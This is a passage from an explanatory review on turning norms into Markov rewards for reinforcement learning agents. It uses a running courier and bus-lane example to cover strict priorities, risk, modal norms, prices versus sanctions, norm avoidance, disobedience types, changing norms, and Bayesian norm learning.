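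Strict priority also breaks continuity. Suppose the courier can take the lane or either of two lawful roads, worth 6 and 7. The road worth 7 ranks above the road worth 6, but mixing it with any chance of the lane makes it rank below. Strict priority does satisfy independence, because mixing two options with the same third one shrinks their differences in violations and in earnings by the same factor, which preserves their order.

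Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use this difference to explain why strict priorities are easier to work with than caps. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to MDPs and prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite MDP with such a ranked list of rewards has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, which a CMDP may lack.

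They also study a special case in which one outcome is infinitely bad, so the agent first maximises its probability of avoiding that outcome. In their model the bad event ends the process, so this version gives a courier no guidance after her first violation. But their more general theorem lets the first number in the list be a discounted count of violations instead.

### Norms about risk

An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk, whereas a norm might require caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a concave function to the total reward, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The designer might hope to adjust the individual rewards so that their sum equals this concave function of the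 original total.

Skalse and Abate consider rewards that must work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that if two Markov rewards rank all the sequences in the same order, one total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot use another Markov reward to change the total nonlinearly while keeping the same ranking. In a particular environment, where many sequences cannot occur, this is sometimes possible.

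Bowling and colleagues show why an agent that avoids risk may need memory. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It aims to maximise the average total minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the total. If the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

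One form of caution needs no memory if the discount can vary between steps. Suppose the courier values undiscounted total earnings of x at 1 − e^(−αx), where α measures her caution. If the rest of her day has value u, a trip that earns r followed by the rest of the day has the value

(1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) u.

This is a reward plus a multiplier, the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive from memorylessness. Skalse and Abate rule out the same function in their setting, where both totals use one fixed discount factor.

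### Norms about what stays possible

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning. They call such tasks modal because the tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a courier might have to stay within reach of the depot in case of a recall. Two couriers could drive the same route in two cities and only one of them comply, because a bridge back to the depot is open in only one city.

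Skalse and Abate describe such tasks with a reward that depends on the transition function as well as on the state and action. They prove that for any particular transition function, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function, unless the extra dependence makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

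A designer who knows the map can therefore accommodate modal norms by searching backwards from the depot, marking the places with no route back, and penalising entry to them or deleting the actions that lead there. The designer has to repeat the search when a bridge closes. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because reinforcement learning is largely meant for specifying tasks in unknown environments. Modal norms may be most useful in those environments. If a simulation underestimates some dangers, an agent that has learned to avoid risky states may be safer in the real world than one that has learned to avoid only unsafe states.

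### Are such goals irrational?

If the five axioms define rational goals, then a goal that no Markov reward can express is not rational. Bowling and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that constrained MDPs do not always respect their notion of goals and purposes. The best argument for it concerns the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask us to imagine that a coin has landed but we have not seen the result. If it came up heads, our choice makes no difference, and if it came up tails, we should choose whatever we would have chosen without the coin.

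The capped courier poses a problem for this argument. Suppose she draws lots before her trip, with a one-in-four chance of the lane, and draws the road. She would earn more on average by drawing again, and the second draw, taken alone, would also respect the cap. But if she kept drawing until she got the lane, she would use it on every trip. To comply with the cap, she must treat the first draw as binding, even though it changed nothing about the roads or her earnings.

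*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports the opposite reading, that the axioms are too strong. It argues that living things often have goals that are minimum requirements, which can violate independence and continuity just as a cap can. The best strategy may then be random, such as foraging with probability one half, and no scalar reward can capture the goal. This is evidence that such goals are common in nature, but not that they are rational.

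A rule-maker whose preferences satisfy all the axioms can also have good reasons for a cap. If each of 1,000 couriers uses the lane with probability one quarter, about 250 vans will be in it, rarely more than 30 above or below that. The dispatcher may care only about how long the buses are delayed, which depends on the number of vans. That preference looks irrational only when we apply the resulting rule to one courier and ignore the others.

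Whether a goal breaches the axioms can also depend on which lotteries they cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to lotteries that nature draws between deterministic plans before the agent acts. An agent may then value its own randomness, as it does under an entropy bonus, without breaching independence. The cap still breaches it if violations count whether the agent or nature randomizes, because the reversal in the single-trip example would still occur when nature draws the lottery.

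The other norms are harder to call irrational. Strict priority violates only continuity, and the 2025 result shows that it keeps the most useful properties of an ordinary MDP. The clerk's preference for consistency is not irrational, because memorylessness is reasonable only if the present state contains everything that matters for comparing futures, and the original state left out her first choice.

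Abel and Ho treat the axioms as one set of choices among several. In their view, a reward function is like an expression in a language, and its meaning is the preference it represents. Different languages can express different goals. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a range.

A goal that no Markov reward expresses can still be easy to pursue. The linear program gives an exact solution when the goal includes a cap, and Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms for strict priorities, caps, risk and some modal tasks. They also suggest a general method for goals that depend smoothly on several expected totals. The agent estimates how a small change in its policy would affect each total, uses those estimates to work out the effect on the goal, and adjusts the policy in the direction that better meets the goal.

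## What information about a norm is lost once it has become a number?

A Markov reward can give the right policy and still leave out part of the norm behind it. Sanction folding turns a fine of 15 with a detection probability of 0.2 into a deduction of 3 from the courier's lane reward. A toll of 3 on every lane trip produces the same deduction, and so does 3 worth of tyre damage from a rough lane that no rule forbids. All three cases compile to the same MDP, in which the lane earns 7 and the road earns 6.

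A norm-compliant courier should behave differently in these cases. The fine would keep her on the road, where she collects 60. The toll would let her use the lane and collect 70, because paying it makes the trip lawful. The cases also respond differently to enforcement. If the detection probability rises to 0.4, the expected fine rises to 6 and a self-interested courier switches to the road, but the toll and the tyre damage stay at 3. The number 7 alone is not enough to predict whether stricter enforcement would change her choice.

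### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew this distinction for the law in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is a charge for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains that prices in Cooter's sense make people pay for the harm they cause. They suit activities that are sometimes worth the harm. If each van in the bus lane causes bus passengers a loss of 3, a toll of 3 keeps out only the couriers who gain less than 3 from using the lane.

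According to a summary of Cooter's article on the website Living Economics, a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the edge of the forbidden zone, whereas a price does not. The exact size of a sanction therefore matters less. A driver who would gain 4 by speeding obeys the limit whether the expected fine is 5 or 50, but a charge for each extra kilometre per hour would affect her speed whenever the charge changed. The summary adds that some people treat a sanction as a price by discounting it by the chance of being caught, as sanction folding does.

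### A fine at the day-care centre

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied the effect of fining parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5, six centres chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four imposed no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published averages for each centre.

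| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late parents were certain to be caught, so in an MDP this fine would look just like a toll. A popular explanation of the result is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see lateness as a service they had paid for. If so, the fine changed the parents' original reward R by removing the discomfort of being late. Sanction folding assumes that R stays the same, so it would have predicted fewer late pick-ups.

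Gneezy and Rustichini prefer an explanation that also works for self-interested parents. The contract did not specify what would happen to latecomers, so parents could fear something worse than a small fine. Suppose a parent thought that each late pick-up carried a 2 per cent chance of expulsion, which would cost her 1,000 shekels. Her expected cost per late pick-up would be 20 shekels. A fine of 10 shekels would halve that if she believed nothing worse could happen. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents had learned that the centre was lenient. Folding can handle this case if the model includes what parents believe about the sanctions.

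Later studies found the opposite effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey. Respondents anticipated less lateness when there was a fine, and the researchers did not see the predicted shift in moral attitudes. People may not behave as they predict in a survey, but Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied real pick-ups at 32 municipal centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, France. After the town introduced a fine, late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

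The French town had consulted parents, explained the burden on staff, and set fines according to the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude children as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. Comparing one year with the next cannot show which of these features mattered. The three studies suggest that people sometimes respond to more than the expected cost, but not that fines usually increase violations.

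A self-interested planner does not need the distinction between prices and sanctions if its original reward is fixed and the detection probability is known, because every policy then has the same expected total under the fine of 15 as under the toll of 3. Sanction folding therefore suits a program whose designer sets its reward, since attaching a fine to an action does not change the rest of that reward. It does not help a designer who wants the program to obey the law even when breaking it gives a higher expected total. Nor does it help a designer who needs to predict how people will respond, because a fine can make people feel less guilty about the action.

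### Escaping a norm without breaking it

Suppose vans carrying medicine may use the bus lane. The courier could buy a packet of aspirin for 0.5 before each trip and use the lane lawfully. She would earn 9.5 a trip, and no fine could deter her, because she never commits a violation. Action removal would not stop her either, since the lane remains available to vans carrying medicine.

Alcaraz calls this problem norm avoidance. He compares it to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. In one version of Pac-Man, the player may eat an orange ghost only when next to it, supposedly in self-defence. A player that earns points for eating ghosts therefore has a reason to approach them.

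Alcaraz uses separate functions for two facts that a violation penalty combines. The compliance function C is −1 if the agent does what the norm tells it not to do, and 0 otherwise. The defeat function D, which is unrelated to the detection function, is −1 if an exception has made the norm inapplicable, and 0 otherwise. The violation function is then

V = min(0, C − D).

For the courier with the aspirin, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. V is also 0 for a courier on the road, so a penalty based on V is the same for both.

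An agent that uses an exception is not always avoiding the norm. Alcaraz excuses an agent if something else defeated the norm and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. He also excuses an agent that defeated the norm while lawfully pursuing another goal, if it could not have reached that goal otherwise. His formal definition appears to require both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because the only road is blocked would then count as avoiding the norm, although he considers its behaviour correct, so one excuse should be enough.

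Under one definition, an agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. A courier who buys aspirin as a pretext for defeating the norm is therefore responsible, but one whose dispatcher has already loaded medicine is not. The agent has to remember this responsibility because the action that looks unlawful may come much later.

Alcaraz proposes three ways to rank an agent's aims:

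- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward. The agent reaches as many of its goals as it can, then minimises all non-compliance, whoever defeated the norm.
- **Lex-O** uses the ranking of Lex-C but excuses non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal.

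He compared them in six small environments without randomness. A policy that maximised reward alone behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. In one environment, a car finds its road blocked and may drive on the pavement, although a longer detour is open. Lex chooses the pavement because the car did not cause the blockage, while Lex-C takes the detour.

In another environment, an agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. Taking less just to qualify is avoidance. But if the agent takes less to leave energy for its neighbours, which is also one of its goals, Alcaraz thinks it should be free to buy from the grid afterwards. Only Lex-O does so. Alcaraz accepts that others may disagree, in which case Lex-C would be correct in all six environments.

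Alcaraz built the environments from the conditions in his definition, so the results show that Lex-O implements the definition but not that the definition covers every loophole. The methods do not address agents that help each other by defeating one another's norms. They also need C and D separately, so they cannot be added to a compiled MDP that contains only violation penalties.

### Explaining a violation afterwards

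When a trip breaks several norms, listing the deductions separately is enough to identify which ones. If the courier's lane trip also breaks the noise rule, the record lists 3 for the lane and 1 for the noise instead of a total of 4. Finding out why she broke them requires more information.

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm and distinguish four types. They argue that an institution should respond differently to each type and to unintentional violations.

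| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction the agent and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical care | Record the breach but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to change a rule that hinders health education | Sanction the agent and consider reforming the norm |
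| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines do not matter | Sanction the agent but do not treat the case as a call for reform |
| Unintentional violation | An agent does not know that a norm applies | Respond more mildly and make the norm clearer |

The proposed system stores the norms separately from the enforcement policy, so waiving a sanction does not erase the breach. In a compiled reward, by contrast, a waived breach and a lawful trip both have a deduction of 0. The system also keeps a record of each case, including the context, the evidence and the agent's own account. It accepts a justification only if it is relevant, is consistent with that account and does not conflict with reliable evidence. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and it assumes that the institution never classifies a case wrongly.

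Intent is difficult to recover from a policy. If roadworks divert the courier into the bus lane, a log of her actions shows that she chose the road and entered the lane by accident. But if someone else had already subtracted the fine and gave her only the resulting reward of 7, her policy would select the lane on every trip without her knowing that any norm existed. These violations would be unintentional under the definition of Slavkovik and colleagues. Showing her the norm later would not change what she knew at the time.

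### When the norms change

If the city abolishes the bus-lane fine, the lane's reward should return to 10, but a designer who kept only the compiled reward of 7 does not know how much to add back. In *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, Krishnamoorthy (2019) criticises earlier normative MDPs for assuming that the set of norms never changes and for keeping only the sanctions once the planning is done. This would be a serious limitation for a household robot that works for years and meets new norms.

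Keeping the original reward solves only part of the problem, because the designer still has to find a new policy. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, reduce this work by replacing one large model with many small ones:

1. Build an ordinary MDP for the task, without norms.
2. For each set of norms that can be active in the same state, add their penalties to a copy of this MDP, solve it and store the policy.
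3. During the task, identify the norms that are active now and follow the policy for that set.

If no more than two of 20 norms can be active together, the designer needs at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 small MDPs, compared with over a million possible combinations of norms. Adding another norm leaves those 211 unchanged and requires at most 21 new MDPs, one for the norm alone and one for its combination with each of the others. But if all the norms can be active together, this advantage disappears.

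The researchers compared the two approaches in 50 random trials. With more than 20 norms, they could not solve the full model on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The time needed for the full model grew exponentially with the number of norms, while the time for the small MDPs grew polynomially when only a limited number could interact. The modular policy earned somewhat less reward than the full model, possibly because the agent sometimes went in loops.

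A loop can arise because each policy considers only the norms in its own MDP. In one traffic example, the agent headed for a highway without considering the direction rule there, then had to turn back and take another highway. Two policies can also send the agent back and forth between the same two states. When the agent detects a loop, it switches to a policy that covers all the norms involved. This stops the loop but does not recover the time already lost.

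The agent also needs to know which norms are active. Krishnamoorthy's thesis uses a decision tree, in which a robot might check whether the hallway is on fire and then whether its owner is there. Each point in the tree can store the norms that apply given the answers so far, so the robot can act before it has checked everything, or when it cannot observe part of the situation.

### When the agent is unsure which norms hold

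A deduction of 3 can also come from uncertainty about the norm itself. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan introduce norm-augmented Markov games, which extend MDPs to several agents and give each agent beliefs about the norms they share. The reward for a step is

R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) Σ_{ν in N} C(ν) ν(h).

Here P(N | h) is the agent's belief, given the history h, that N is the set of norms in force. C(ν) is the agent's cost for violating norm ν, and ν(h) is 1 if h violates ν and 0 otherwise. If the courier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a norm forbids the lane, and the cost of violating it is 10, she deducts 3 and uses the lane.

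Evidence should change this deduction. Suppose other couriers choose the road 90 per cent of the time if the norm exists and 50 per cent if it does not. After seeing one courier choose the road, she should raise her belief in the norm to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 44 per cent. The expected fine rises to about 4.4, which makes the lane worth 5.6, so she switches to the road. She could not make this update from the number 3 alone. A fixed expected fine represents a sanction only as a motive to comply, although Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions also provide evidence that a norm exists.

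In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated world with apple fields and a river that needed cleaning. The experienced agents followed five of 68 candidate norms. The learner accepted a norm once its confidence in that norm reached 95 per cent. By the end, it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had accepted were real.

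The learner made some errors by confusing what agents did with what the norms required. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners but often struggled to reach them, so the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 40 per cent. It also inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because the river was cleaned regularly and it never observed them moving under those conditions. A designer can find and correct these beliefs if the agent stores them separately, but not if they have already been combined into a single numerical penalty.

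Averaging over every possible set of norms would have taken too much computation, so the agents either followed all norms above a confidence threshold or sampled a set to follow for a while. In an experiment on passing norms to new agents, they sampled again every ten steps and could abandon an obligation before completing it. This may help explain why the group eventually forgot its obligations.

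### What a stored copy of the norms can repair

A designer can avoid some of these losses by keeping the original NMDP alongside the compiled MDP, including the original rewards, the deleted actions, and each norm's sanction and detection probability. The designer can then tell a fine from a toll, identify which norm a trip broke, and rebuild the model when a norm changes. The designer still has to solve the rebuilt model and, if the agent is unsure about the norms, must also store the agent's beliefs and the evidence for them.

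A stored norm does not include its purpose. The rule "vans carrying medicine may use the bus lane" applies equally to a courier delivering medicine and to one who carries a packet of aspirin just to use the lane. To treat them differently, the designer has to specify what the exception is for and record who caused it to apply. The stored norm also does not show what an agent knew when it acted, unless someone recorded this at the time, and it cannot be used to predict whether a new fine will change people's attitudes.

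Storing the norms also doesn't change the behavior of an agent that still chooses actions from the compiled reward alone. A courier with a reward of 7 for the lane and 6 for the road will use the lane whether the deduction is recorded as a fine or a toll. If a fine means she should obey the norm, the designer must remove the lane as an option, increase its penalty, or give her a separate objective that ranks compliance above reward.
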